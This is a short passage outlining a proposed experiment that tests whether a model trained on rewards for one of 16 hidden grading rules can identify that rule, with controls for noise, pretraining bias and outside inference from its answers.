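To measure how well a reward can be recovered from a trained policy, a researcher could choose one of 16 unusual grading rules at random, such as a preference for answers of a certain length, and train copies of a model on rewards with different amounts of noise or different numbers of levels. The researcher would then ask each copy to pick its rule from the list. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. Copies trained on rewards unrelated to any rule would show whether pretraining already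 biases the model towards some answers.

The researcher would also need to record how well each copy follows its rule. A model might follow a rule that it can't describe, so a wrong description would not show that the rewards had concealed the rule. A model might also infer the rule from its own answers, as an outsider could. To check whether the trained model has any further information about the rule, the researcher could give a second model only those answers and compare how well the two models identify the rule.
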